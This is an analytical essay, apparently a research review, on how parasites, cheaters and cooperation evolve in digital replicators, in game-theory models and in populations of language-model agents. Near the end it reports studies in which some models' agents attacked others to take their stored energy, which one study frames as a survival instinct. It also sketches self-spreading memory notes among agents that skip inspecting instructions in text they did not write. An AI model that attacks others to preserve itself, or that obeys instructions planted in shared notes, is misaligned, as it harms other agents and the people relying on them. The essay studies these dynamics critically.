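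This happens because the ratio of benefit to cost shrinks as both grow. At the start, mutual cooperation pays 2 and the benefit is three times the cost. If the cost C rises to 5 and the benefit B to 8, mutual cooperation pays 3, but the benefit is only 1.6 times the cost. The share of defections that generous tit-for-tat can forgive without rewarding a constant defector then falls from 67% to 37.5%. Win-stay-lose-shift needs a benefit of at least twice the cost, so it fails once C passes about 2.33, when mutual cooperation pays only a third of a point more than at the start.

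AI agents may be able to change their payoffs deliberately, by writing new tools or agreeing on new kinds of deals. Two honest traders might move from small data sets to large ones that are worth more but take much more work to clean. Both would earn more, so the script would copy them, and their successors would inherit the habit of making large deals. A cheat who sends junk saves far more work in a large deal than in a small one. Agents can also learn to make such deals within a single epoch, so the stakes could rise much faster than through random mutation.

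If mutations raise the benefit of cooperating but not its cost, cooperation remains stable, so a tool that makes data more valuable without making it harder to clean should do no harm. If costs rise faster than benefits, cooperation even becomes more common, although agents gain less from it. An operator should therefore track the ratio of benefit to cost, since the total value of trade can keep growing until cooperation collapses.

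The collapse isn't part of a cycle, because nothing in the model restores the old payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin also tested a version in which a cheated cooperator could evolve to recover part of the benefit it gave away, as a trader might by reusing the data it had cleaned. Cooperation still collapsed at first, but then the game became the snowdrift game, and strategies that alternate between cooperating and defecting took over.

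### Why the final state can mislead

If a population cycles, its final state depends on when the experiment stops. García and van Veelen describe an early study by David Fogel in which cooperation emerged among 100 agents that began as defectors. Most runs lasted 200 generations and a few lasted 1,000, which was too short to see whether cooperation would collapse. Kristian Lindgren ran similar simulations for up to 90,000 generations and found cycles.

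Suppose that the market regularly spends 800 epochs in cooperation and then 200 in defection. A 500-epoch run that starts at a random point in the cycle has a 30% chance of showing only cooperation. Repeating the run doesn't help if every run starts at the beginning of the cooperative phase. Twenty such runs would all end in cooperation, which would look like strong evidence that cooperation lasts.

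The better measure is the time average, the share of swaps in which agents cooperate over a run long enough to include many cycles. To check that runs are long enough, researchers can start some with honest agents and others with cheats, and continue until both sets have about the same average. If the averages stay different however long the runs last, the starting mix has a lasting effect and the population isn't simply cycling.

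An operator can't tell from a time average of 80% whether one swap in five fails throughout the run or the whole market breaks down for 200 epochs at a time. The average also doesn't measure exploitation, since mutual defection lowers it without any victims. Most of the exploitation happens while defectors are spreading through a population of cooperators, so experimenters should count one-sided swaps separately.

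The four views disagree on several questions that these models leave open. Pessimists would expect parasites wherever programs copy themselves, while those who emphasize control would expect the outcome to depend on who selects the programs. It is also unclear whether stored resources and lasting memory help exploiters or honest agents more, and whether memory would shorten the cycles or only slow them down. The hardest question is how selection affects language models, whose habits come from training and whose mutations come from other language models. No payoff table includes these influences, which might lead a population to settle on honesty, settle on exploitation or keep moving between the two.

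## Do open digital ecosystems always produce parasites?

Pessimists about exploitation can cite Tierra, a simulated computer full of self-copying programs, where parasites appeared although nobody designed any. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) traced one parasite to a single flipped bit. In later systems, parasites have wiped out their hosts, lived alongside them or disappeared, and some systems have many destructive programs but no parasites. Much of this variation comes from what each designer allowed programs to do with one another's code.

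### How Tierra's parasites arose

Tierra's memory, which Ray calls the soup, usually holds 60,000 machine instructions. Each program has its own block of memory and its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running a few instructions. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins deleting programs. It starts with the oldest, although programs that cause errors move up the queue. Copying flips a bit about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so one in 12 to one in 31 copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error. Programs therefore vary, pass on their differences and leave different numbers of copies, but nobody gives them a task or a score.

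Each run began with one program of 80 instructions, which copies itself as follows:

1. It searches memory for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of that length for its offspring.
3. It calls its copying routine, which copies the program one instruction at a time.
4. It divides, which gives the offspring a processor of its own, and returns to step 2.

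Tierran programs locate code by pattern instead of by numerical address. To reach its copying routine, a program gives a short pattern, and the computer searches in both directions for the nearest match, usually up to a distance of 200 to 400 instructions. The search can extend into other programs. A program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run any program's code.

The pattern 1100 marks the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program, so one flipped bit can turn the first into the second. A program with this mutation has an end marker where its copying routine starts, so it calculates its length as 45 and produces offspring with only the first 45 instructions, which don't include a copying routine. When one of these offspring calls the routine, the search continues into neighboring memory and finds the copying routine of an 80-instruction program. The small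 program's processor runs that code and makes another 45-instruction program. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, or a few minutes on the larger computers that Ray used.

This parasite does not directly harm its host, because it uses its own processor time and the host can still use the routine. But it has only 45 instructions to copy, compared with the host's 80, so it multiplies faster if every program gets equal time. Ray could also allocate time in proportion to length. The parasite would then get 45/80 of the host's time for roughly 45/80 of the work, and most of its advantage would disappear. Small parasites proliferated in the runs that favored small programs, so their success depended partly on a setting Ray had chosen.

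### Resistance, hyperparasites and cheaters

Some programs with 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. A 51-instruction parasite later evolved that could live with a resistant host, although 14 other parasites of the same length could not.

Hyperparasites exploit parasites. One of them differed from the original program by 19 instructions. When a parasite calls the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and loads the hyperparasite's location and length into the parasite's processor. From then on, that processor makes copies of the hyperparasite. The parasite therefore loses its processor time, whereas the first hosts kept theirs.

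Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Some of these evolved to rely on a neighbor of the same type to pass control back to them. This helped them shrink to 61 instructions, but they could no longer reproduce alone. Cheaters with 27 instructions then settled between such neighbors and captured the processor as control passed from one to the next. This history fits the view that neither cooperation nor exploitation lasts.

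Parasites and hosts could also coexist. With mutation switched off, the numbers of original hosts and 45-instruction parasites rose and fell in cycles. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine, so their calls failed and the resulting errors moved them up the reaper's queue, allowing the hosts to recover. Parasites also preserved variety. Of 20 initial host lengths, only 8 remained after 30 million instructions without a parasite. With a parasite present, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's own. Three populations in Ray's experiments died out, probably because of too much mutation rather than parasites.

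### What parasites do to hosts in Avida

Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, can't show whether parasites arise on their own. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that Avida's free-living programs cannot evolve into pathogens, or pathogens into free-living programs. But researchers can run the same hosts with and without parasites, which makes Avida useful for studying the effects of parasites.

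In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014), hosts gained resources by performing any of nine logic functions, and harder functions yielded no more than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

The hardest function, EQU, tests whether two inputs are equal. It evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. A host could escape infection by switching to a function that parasites didn't perform. But parasites often kept the ability to perform four or five functions, including ones hosts had abandoned. Hosts therefore had to find new functions, which were usually harder.

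Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by running hosts against parasites that no longer evolved, and against a replay of parasites' changes from an earlier run. In both cases the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to them. The arms race itself therefore seems to have contributed to the hosts' complexity.

More complex hosts were no better off, because they got no extra reward for performing harder functions and still lost most of their processor time when infected. Similarly, when an operator sees AI agents develop elaborate new skills, the population could be under attack.

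The parasites died out in 12 of the 50 runs. In the replay, where they couldn't adapt to their current hosts, they died out in 30. Once extinct, parasites couldn't return in Avida, but in Tierra another flipped bit could produce a new one.

### When programs can overwrite each other

Ray protected programs from being overwritten because programs in an older game, Core War, tended to destroy each other on contact. Two recent systems leave out that protection and show more destruction than parasitism.

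*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and no working replicator. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program and separated the halves again. Either half could overwrite the other. In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. Such a program destroys its partner by writing a copy of itself over it, but this isn't parasitism like Tierra's, because the program carries its own copying code.

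New replicators were vulnerable too. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one working replicator to a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs, partly because other strings could overwrite it first. In a version that used the Z80 processor's instructions, several kinds of replicator often coexisted until a more capable kind replaced them. These are cases of competition between replicators, and none depends on a lineage that has lost its own copying code.

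In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) revised the explanation of where the replicators come from. The 2024 paper had attributed them mainly to interactions between programs. But in a follow-up that tested directly for self-copying, it took about 5 million tested programs to find a replicator in the interacting soup, and only about 94,000 when programs were sampled at random from a well-chosen mix of bytes. Replicators could appear without interaction, though they needed it to take over. Similarly, a copying error can create a parasite, but the parasite spreads only if it can reach hosts.

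*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and modify Core War programs, known as warriors. Warriors share a memory in which any of them can change any instruction, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. In every round, an algorithm searched for a new warrior that could beat the champions of earlier rounds. Later champions beat or tied a larger share of human-written warriors they had never faced, and separate runs converged on similar behavior with different code. When new warriors were tested against ten past champions instead of one, rock-paper-scissors cycles became 77% less common.

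Parasites had little to gain in this experiment because the algorithm, rather than the warriors, chose which programs to carry into the next round. Borrowing an opponent's copying code would help a warrior only if it helped to win a battle. Kumar and colleagues expect that language-model systems will probably enter similar arms races as more of them interact in the real world. Their experiment shows that a language model can supply useful mutations for an arms race, but they leave the study of populations that evolve together in a shared environment to future work.

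### The argument that parasite-free populations can't last

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that parasites are unavoidable. A simple replicator needs instructions for making copying machinery and a tag that marks it for copying. If the two are at least partly separate, an error can delete some of the instructions and leave the tag intact. The machinery still copies the shortened version, and copies it faster than the original.

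A replicator could prevent this by making its entire sequence the tag, so that any deletion would stop the copying. But checking all of it slows replication. When there are no parasites, replicators with a less thorough check multiply faster and take over, and parasites can then invade. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness if maintaining its rules for retaliation reduces its fitness.

Koonin and colleagues put this into equations. Let R be the number of hosts, P the number of parasites and K the capacity of the environment. Parasites copy themselves q times as fast as hosts and use 1/q of the resources. The strength of the hosts' defense is e, and α determines how much it slows the hosts themselves. If hosts and parasites also die at the same rate d, then

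dR/dt = R²L/(1 + αe) − dR

dP/dt = qPRL/(1 + e) − dP

where L = 1 − (R + P/q)/K is the share of capacity still free. R² appears because one host has to copy another, and PR because a parasite needs a host to copy it.

Before any parasites arrive, a stable host population has RL = d(1 + αe). Substituting this into the second equation shows that a few parasites will decline only if

(1 + e)/(1 + αe) > q

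For a parasite with Tierra's lengths, q is 80/45, or about 1.78. If α is 0.1, the defense works once e exceeds 0.95, and it then slows the hosts' copying by about 9%. If α is 0.6, no defense is strong enough, because the left side cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

Without any defense, the logarithm of P/R grows at the rate (q − 1)RL. This rate is positive whenever q is greater than 1 and hosts and free capacity remain, so parasites keep gaining on hosts until the hosts die out. The parasites then die out too, because nothing is left to copy them. The equations allow lasting coexistence only if the two sides of the invasion condition are exactly equal. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts: you must differ to coevolve* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018) studies when coexistence is stable in well-mixed models like this one.

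The argument is not a mathematical proof, as Koonin and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that copying introduces errors, that the tag is separable, that shorter replicators copy faster and that defense always reduces fitness at least slightly. They support the last assumption with thermodynamics, because erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Eric van Nimwegen, whose review appears with the paper, accepts the evolutionary argument but considers the thermodynamics irrelevant. It does seem irrelevant for software, because the minimum is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature, and in a population of 100 agents, selection has little effect on a trait that reduces fitness by much less than 1%. A defense with a small enough effect on fitness could still disappear through drift or copying errors, but selection wouldn't reliably remove it.

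Tierra also shows how a defense that burdens its hosts might last. Resistant 79-instruction programs sometimes dominated the soup for long periods, while new parasites kept appearing and failing to invade. These repeated failed invasions select for hosts that keep their defenses, much as a few surviving defectors help tit-for-tat persist. Parasites keep arising in such a population but never become common, so even if parasites always arise, they may not always persist.

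### How space and compartments protect hosts

These equations also assume that any host can meet any parasite. In 1991, Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg studied replicators that interact only with their neighbors. They used a hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each type helps to copy the next and the last helps to copy the first. In a well-mixed hypercycle, selection favors receiving help but not giving it, so helping is hard to maintain (Hogeweg, 2025, in *Prebiotic evolution*). A parasite that takes help from one type and gives none can destroy the whole ring.

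*Spatio-temporal Dynamics in the Origin of Genetic Information* reports that on a grid, hypercycles with five or more types form rotating spiral waves that resist parasites. All long-term descendants come from the center of a spiral, so a parasite in the outer arms eventually leaves none. A parasite also rarely finds areas where the one type it needs is abundant, according to Complexity Explorables, a collection of interactive simulations. Spirals also compete, and faster-rotating ones take over the territory of slower ones. This competition favors replicators that help others, unlike selection in the mixed system.

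The protection has limits. Boerlijst and Hogeweg introduced parasites from outside but didn't include continuing mutation. Hogeweg notes that mutants can create shortcuts in the ring and that the spatial hypercycle is only partly stable against them. The spirals also don't reproduce as units, so the system can't recover once they are gone. Using a different spatial model, Hogeweg and Boerlijst found in *Spatial gradients enhance persistence of hypercycles* (1995) that hypercycles could survive even strong parasites if molecules decayed faster in some places than in others.

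In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) studied replicators whose copying mechanism could evolve. Short parasites arose almost immediately. The hosts evolved to copy more slowly, which reduced the parasites' advantage, and developed increasingly complex ways to tell their own kind from parasites. New parasites kept arising from mutated hosts rather than from older parasites, so eliminating one lineage would not have ended parasitism.

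The clearest case of parasites vanishing comes from *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, which models genes that share small compartments that grow and divide. Parasitic genes that copied themselves up to 50% faster than useful ones made up a quarter of all genes at the start, but had practically disappeared after about 16 generations. When a cell divides, chance gives some daughter cells fewer parasites than others, and those cells do better. The test added parasites only at the start, so it shows that compartments can remove parasites but doesn't rule out copying errors producing new ones.

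### Which conditions apply to language-model agents

None of these experiments used a population of language-model agents that share files or memories, but such agents could meet many of the same conditions.

| Condition | Example | Counterpart among language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can run each other's code | Tierra | Tools or prompts that any agent can use |
| Parasites can use a host's processor time | Avida | Tool calls that the tool's owner pays for |
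| Programs can overwrite each other | Computational Life and Core War | Shared files that any agent can edit |
| Shorter replicators copy faster | Tierra, when programs get equal time | Short prompts, if agents pay for the text they process |

The prompts in the market of 100 agents don't copy themselves, so a prompt that loses half its text gets no extra copies just for being short. The loss helps only if it saves the agent money. Suppose agents record the results of their data checks in a shared file. An agent whose prompt has lost its instruction to check data can read the file instead, much as Tierra's parasite runs its neighbor's copying routine. The agents that do check lose nothing directly, but the free rider saves the cost of checking and may end up with a larger balance.

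In Tierra, the hosts recovered when they became scarce because they still had their own copying routines. The checkers might not recover, because if everyone can read the file equally well, a checker benefits no more from its own work than a free rider does. Free riders can then spread until the file is useless. Checkers can recover only if they gain something extra from checking, such as getting the results first.

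Memory notes are closer to true replicators, because agents copy them without waiting for the script. Suppose each copy of a note reaches ten new agents a week, one in ten saves it, and the agents then delete half of all copies. The number of copies doubles and then halves, so it stays the same. If the agents delete only a third, the number grows by a third each week until most agents have a copy.

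Whether agents pass on such a note depends on how they treat instructions in text they didn't write. They can inspect a note before saving it, which Tierra's copying routine could not do. But inspection takes time and money, and after 200 epochs without a harmful note, agents that skip it may have larger balances and more copies. Koonin and colleagues' argument would then apply, and the agents would be easy hosts for the next parasite. Occasional harmful notes could preserve inspection, but only if agents that save them lose more money than they gained by skipping it.

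## Do stored and shared resources reward exploiters?

An agent that skips inspection or cheats outright can live for many epochs on the money it saves, and it can also steal other agents' savings. But overusing a shared stock, such as a fishery, reduces what everyone can take later, including the overuser. Whether this loss restrains overuse depends on who bears it and when.

### Living on past gains

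Suppose each agent in the market plays one ten-round donation game a week, with b = 3 and c = 1. For ten weeks, a single defector meets only unconditional cooperators and earns 300, while honest agents that meet each other earn 200. Then the unconditional cooperators die out and only tit-for-tat players remain. The defector now earns 3 a week and the others earn about 20, so it would come last in a ranking by weekly earnings. But the script ranks agents by balance, which keeps the defector ahead for another five weeks. If each copy receives a duplicate of its parent's balance, the copies are ahead too, and five weeks of copying turn one defector into 18, even though exploitation is no longer profitable.

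The result depends on what a copy inherits. If parent and copy split the balance, each gets about 150 and neither reaches the top five again. If copies start with nothing, the five made each week are the poorest agents a week later, so the script deletes them and copying has no lasting effect. These inheritance rules lead to very different populations, although none of them changes what an agent gains by cheating in a single swap.

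### When theft stops paying

Agents can also exploit others by stealing what they have stored. *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2011) models agents that collect resources from their environment and split into two copies when their store reaches a fixed size, each with half the store. Defectors spend resources to attack a random agent and take up to a fixed amount from its store. Cooperators don't steal. Deaths are random and copies behave exactly like their parents, so the model includes selection but no learning or mutation.

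If every victim had a full store, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and defectors would take over. But thieves drain their victims. As defectors spread, the average haul shrinks, and once it falls far enough, cooperators multiply faster. When deaths are rare, the two types can coexist at the point where the average haul equals the cost of an attack. Requejo and Camacho estimate the share of cooperators at that point as

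ρ = E_c/(E_r − E_r²/(2E_s))

where E_c is the cost of an attack, E_r is the most a thief can take and E_s is the store at which an agent splits. If agents split at 1,000 units and a thief can take 600 at a cost of 210, half the population cooperates. At a cost of 420 or more the thieves disappear, even though robbing a rich victim would still bring a profit of up to 180. The formula is rough, but simulations produced the same pattern, and the final mix didn't depend on the starting mix.

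Scarcity can also protect cooperators. In a simpler model from *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013), each agent holds either one unit or nothing, and a defector needs a unit to attack. If defectors lose that unit in half of their attacks, cooperators die out when supplies are plentiful. They survive when supplies are scarce enough that a defector with a unit attacks more than about 7.6 times in the time the environment takes to supply one unit per agent. Most defectors then have nothing to attack with, partly because they rob each other. If defectors lose their unit in only a quarter of attacks, the threshold rises to about 64, so supplies must be much scarcer for cooperators to survive.

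The protection also requires a population limit separate from the resource, such as the market's 100 places. In the 2011 model, the supply determines the number of agents, so a smaller supply shrinks the population without changing its mix.

### Deals limited by the poorer side

Wealth can help honest agents if it determines how large a deal they can make. Chadefaux and Helbing (2010), in *How Wealth Accumulation Can Promote Cooperation*, placed 10,000 players on a grid. Each played the prisoner's dilemma and other games with its four neighbours and then imitated the most successful of them. The poorer partner's wealth set the stakes, so a player with 100 units who met one with 2 could lose only a small amount.

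Defectors did well at first, and cooperators almost disappeared. The few survivors were in clusters of cooperators, where they had grown rich. These cooperators could make large deals with each other but only small ones with the defectors, who had become poor, so they took over nearly the whole grid. When wealth did not accumulate, defectors tended to win. Players changed by imitation, a form of learning, and none died or reproduced. The market pairs agents at random, so its honest agents would have no clusters in which to build such a lead.

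Lee, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation*, calculated the size of this effect for players arranged in a line. If cooperation has a benefit of 1 and a cost of c, a cooperator between two other cooperators earns 2(1 − c), while a defector next to one cooperator earns 1. Without wealth, cooperators therefore advance if c is below 0.5. With wealth, the limit rises to about 0.695, so the benefit has to exceed only about 1.44 times the cost instead of twice the cost.

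Above c = 0.5, cooperators at first lose ground at the boundary between the two groups. But cooperators near the boundary grow richer, which slows the retreat and gives them more time to grow richer still. They start to advance once each player near the boundary is about 1/(2(1 − c)) times as rich as its neighbor on the defectors' side, or 25% richer at c = 0.6. Random imitation helps them because it keeps the boundary in place longer. A player that switches strategy keeps its wealth, so the model doesn't show what would happen if copies inherited wealth.

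An entry fee can have a similar effect. In *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games*, large clusters of defectors become too poor to take part because they earn less than the fee. But other rules would favour a rich exploiter. In *A Model of Wealth Accumulation*, Gibaud and Weibull (2017) consider the possibility that wealthier individuals are more likely to win conflicts. If so, an exploiter's early gains would help it take more.

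### Who pays for overuse

Suppose ten agents fish a lake that can hold 1,000 fish. Between rounds, a stock of R fish grows by 0.2R(1 − R/1,000). Growth is highest at a stock of 500, when it adds 50 fish. If the lake starts with 550 fish and each agent takes 5 per round, the stock lasts forever. If one agent takes 15 instead, the total catch rises to 60, and the lake can supply that for only 26 rounds.

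The overuser exploits the other nine, since it leaves them worse off than if everyone had taken 5. If each agent eats 4 fish per round and saves the rest, the overuser has 286 fish when the lake fails and the others have 26 each. The collapse hurts the overuser too, but later, because it can live on its savings for another 71 rounds while the others can live on theirs for only 6.

A shared stock therefore doesn't automatically select against overuse. The overuser is richer than its neighbours in every round, so a script that copied the richest agents would produce more overusers and empty the lake faster. Collapse could favour restraint if there were many lakes and agents from the healthy ones repopulated the empty ones. Within a single lake, restraint can spread only if, at some level of the stock, it makes an agent richer than overuse does.

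### The oscillating tragedy of the commons

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, studied that possibility. A tragedy of the commons occurs when individuals acting in their own interest use up a shared resource and all end up worse off. In the model, strategies change the resource and the resource changes the payoffs. Their first example uses the prisoner's dilemma when the resource is plentiful and reverses the incentives when it is depleted:

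| Own move | Partner's move | Plentiful resource | Depleted resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 |

Let x be the share of cooperators and n the state of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (plentiful). Payoffs between these extremes are a weighted average of the two columns. The replicator equation then becomes

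ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

and the resource follows

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(θx − (1 − x))

Here θ is how fast cooperators restore the resource compared with how fast defectors degrade it, and a small ε means that the resource changes slowly compared with the strategies. The factor 1 − 2n makes cooperators increase when n is below one half and decrease when it is above. With θ = 2, the resource recovers whenever more than a third of the population cooperates. The population goes through a cycle:

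1. The resource is depleted, so cooperation pays and cooperators spread.
2. Cooperators restore the resource.
3. Defection now pays, and defectors take over.
4. Defectors deplete the resource again.

In this example the cycle repeats forever, with swings whose size depends on the starting point. It is slightly odd that mutual cooperation pays more in the depleted state, but this comes from the symmetry of the example, and the general version doesn't need it. In that version, R, S, T and P are the four payoffs from top to bottom in the table, with subscript 1 for a plentiful resource and 0 for a depleted one. If defection always pays when the resource is plentiful and cooperation always pays when it is depleted, the swings grow when

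(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀)

The left side compares the advantage of defecting among defectors with that among cooperators when the resource is plentiful. The right side makes the same comparison for the advantage of cooperating when the resource is depleted. In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.17. The swings grow, and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme before suddenly moving to the next. In another example, the two sides are 0.33 and 0.63, and both the population and the resource settle at intermediate levels.

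The most important quantity is S₀ − P₀, which is what an agent gains by cooperating in a depleted environment while others still defect. Increasing it can stop the cycle. If it is negative, the resource collapses for good, even if agents would gain by cooperating once others did. The lake has this problem because an agent that holds back while others overfish catches less. The shared file of data checks from the earlier example has it too.

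The cycle also depends on the kind of resource. In Weitz and colleagues' model, the speed of the environment doesn't affect whether the cycles grow or fade. But Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, found that with a resource that renews itself, such as fish, cycles last only if the environment changes slowly enough compared with strategies. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) reports a similar result for resources that vary from place to place: if they update fast enough, the cycles give way to an equilibrium. A stock that reacts within days may therefore restrain a population of agents better than one that takes months to show damage.

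### Scarcity and rivalry among learning agents

These models fix what each type does, whereas learning agents can become more aggressive as conditions change. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a game called Gathering, in which two agents collected apples that grew back after a delay. Each agent could fire a beam at the other, and two hits removed the victim for a while. The shooter earned nothing for a hit, but had the apples to itself while the victim was gone.

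When apples were plentiful, the Gathering agents learned to collect them and mostly left each other alone. When apples were scarce, they learned to shoot more. In Requejo and Camacho's model, scarcity instead protects cooperators, because defectors need resources to attack and never change how they behave. Firing the beam in Gathering takes only time, so scarcity makes it more attractive. The Gathering agents learned but did not reproduce, so the game shows that aggression can be worth learning but doesn't show that selection favours it.

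Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) combined learning with selection in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*. Agents learned to play two games with a shared resource. In one, apples stopped growing if nobody cleaned a river. Over many games, an evolutionary algorithm also changed the agents' social motives, meaning how much they counted other players' rewards as their own, so selection acted on something like character. Cooperation did poorly when the algorithm selected individuals that met at random. It did much better when cooperative agents met each other, or when each group shared its motives and the algorithm selected those motives by how well the group did.

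Later work has concentrated on open-ended learning, in which agents keep facing new tasks, often because their rivals create them. In the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, hiders built shelters from boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. Locking the ramps deprives a rival of a shared tool, much as the beam deprives it of apples. Language models can now also supply the tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on coding problems that it wrote for itself, and *Digital Red Queen* (2026) had a language model write warriors to beat earlier champions.

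This research makes it plausible that agents in a long-running market would keep inventing new ways to exploit each other and defend themselves. It provides little evidence about stored wealth, because these systems usually start each game or battle from a fresh state. A winner may keep its skills, but it can't use the resources it took in one game to dominate the next.

### Language models that compete for food

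Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language-model agents stored energy that others could steal. The agents lived on a 30 × 30 grid, where moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and finding food added 50. They could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Their prompts described these rules but set no goal.

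In one set of trials, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and both Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. An agent that sat still would die after about 20 steps, and killing its partner at the start could give it about 20 more. Attacking was useful because the killer gained the victim's stored energy, but no trials tested whether agents would attack if killers gained nothing.

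Those percentages fit six trials per model, so 83.3% probably means five attacks. GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7% when an added sentence told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. With six trials in each condition, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts, but if the effect of the added sentence is real, GPT-4o may have been responding to the kind of story it seemed to be in.

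The two-agent trials show how models acted but not how selection affects them. Masumori and Ikegami also ran larger populations for 1,000 steps, in which agents could reproduce while there were fewer than 60 of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents sometimes attacked in these populations too. But every agent in the study received the same basic prompt, so an aggressive parent had no distinct instructions to pass on to its offspring.

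Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how hard it was to survive. The title refers to a law in psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food, traded, fought and paid a fixed amount of food, called upkeep, every turn. The main results come from six runs:

| Upkeep per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
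|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure, but the peak depends on a single run at upkeep 5. Attacks fell as upkeep rose, but this seems to be because fewer agents were alive to fight, rather than because the survivors became much more peaceful. Agents took 648 actions in a run at upkeep 2 and only 201 at upkeep 7, because they died sooner. Attacks made up about 12–13% of actions at upkeep 2 and 9% at upkeep 7. Pasichnyk gives a range of 9–14% under moderate pressure.

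In another run, agents competed for mates instead of food, and none attacked. Eight agents could propose reproduction and eight could accept or refuse. Pasichnyk credits this sexual selection with eliminating aggression, but the run also used a new version of the software, a smaller grid, fewer turns and messaging between agents. Only a matched run without mating could show which of these changes mattered. No agents reproduced in the survival runs, and the mating run produced three births, far too few to show selection for peaceful behavior.

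### Language models that share a fishery

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) combined private stores with a shared stock in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Agents fished a stock that regrew by the same kind of rule as the lake above, ate a fixed amount, saved the rest and starved if their savings ran out. They could also punish each other and vote on a rule for the group. They were not told how their actions affected their payoffs. Some groups began with altruistic norms such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with selfish norms or a mixture.

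Among simple rule-based agents, altruistic groups lasted longest when the fish stock regrew slowly (a growth rate of 0.2). When it regrew quickly (0.6), altruists sometimes starved because they fished too little, and mixed groups did best. Among language models, altruistic groups outlasted selfish ones under slow regrowth only with the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o). Groups of smaller models soon collapsed, whatever norms they started with. Across all seven models, the share of altruists had no statistically significant overall effect (p = 0.106), though its effect differed between models (p = 0.012). Each condition had ten runs of at most 50 rounds.

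Where altruistic groups lasted longer, their survival doesn't show that altruists can resist exploiters, because survival time describes the whole group. A selfish agent in a mixed group could grow rich while the group heads for collapse, like the overuser in the lake. The rule-based agents copied the strategies of richer peers, while the language models only read about their peers' results and adjusted. The language models therefore learned within a run but did not reproduce.

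Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the system. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from successful peers lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those that could learn but not vote lasted 17.6, and those that could vote but not learn lasted 27.1. Learning from the richest agents, which resembles the market's copying rule, thus did little to protect the stock. One likely reason is that the agents with the largest catches look successful until the fish run out.

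### How to test the effect of inherited wealth

The language-model studies don't show whether inherited wealth helps exploiters spread, because no agents in them passed both a strategy and stored resources to their copies. A version of the market could test this. Each agent would pay a weekly running cost and disappear when its balance reached zero, and the script would replace it with a copy of one of that week's highest earners. The script would also erase all memories every week, so only prompts and money would carry over.

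In the first set of runs, each copy would receive a duplicate of its parent's balance. In the second set, each copy would receive an amount drawn at random from the starting balances of copies made in the same week of the first set. Copies would start with similar amounts of money in both sets, but a copy's wealth would depend on what its parent had done only in the first set. If exploitation spread further in the first set, inheritance would be the likely reason. A third set would serve as the lottery control, with chance deciding which agents disappear and which are copied.

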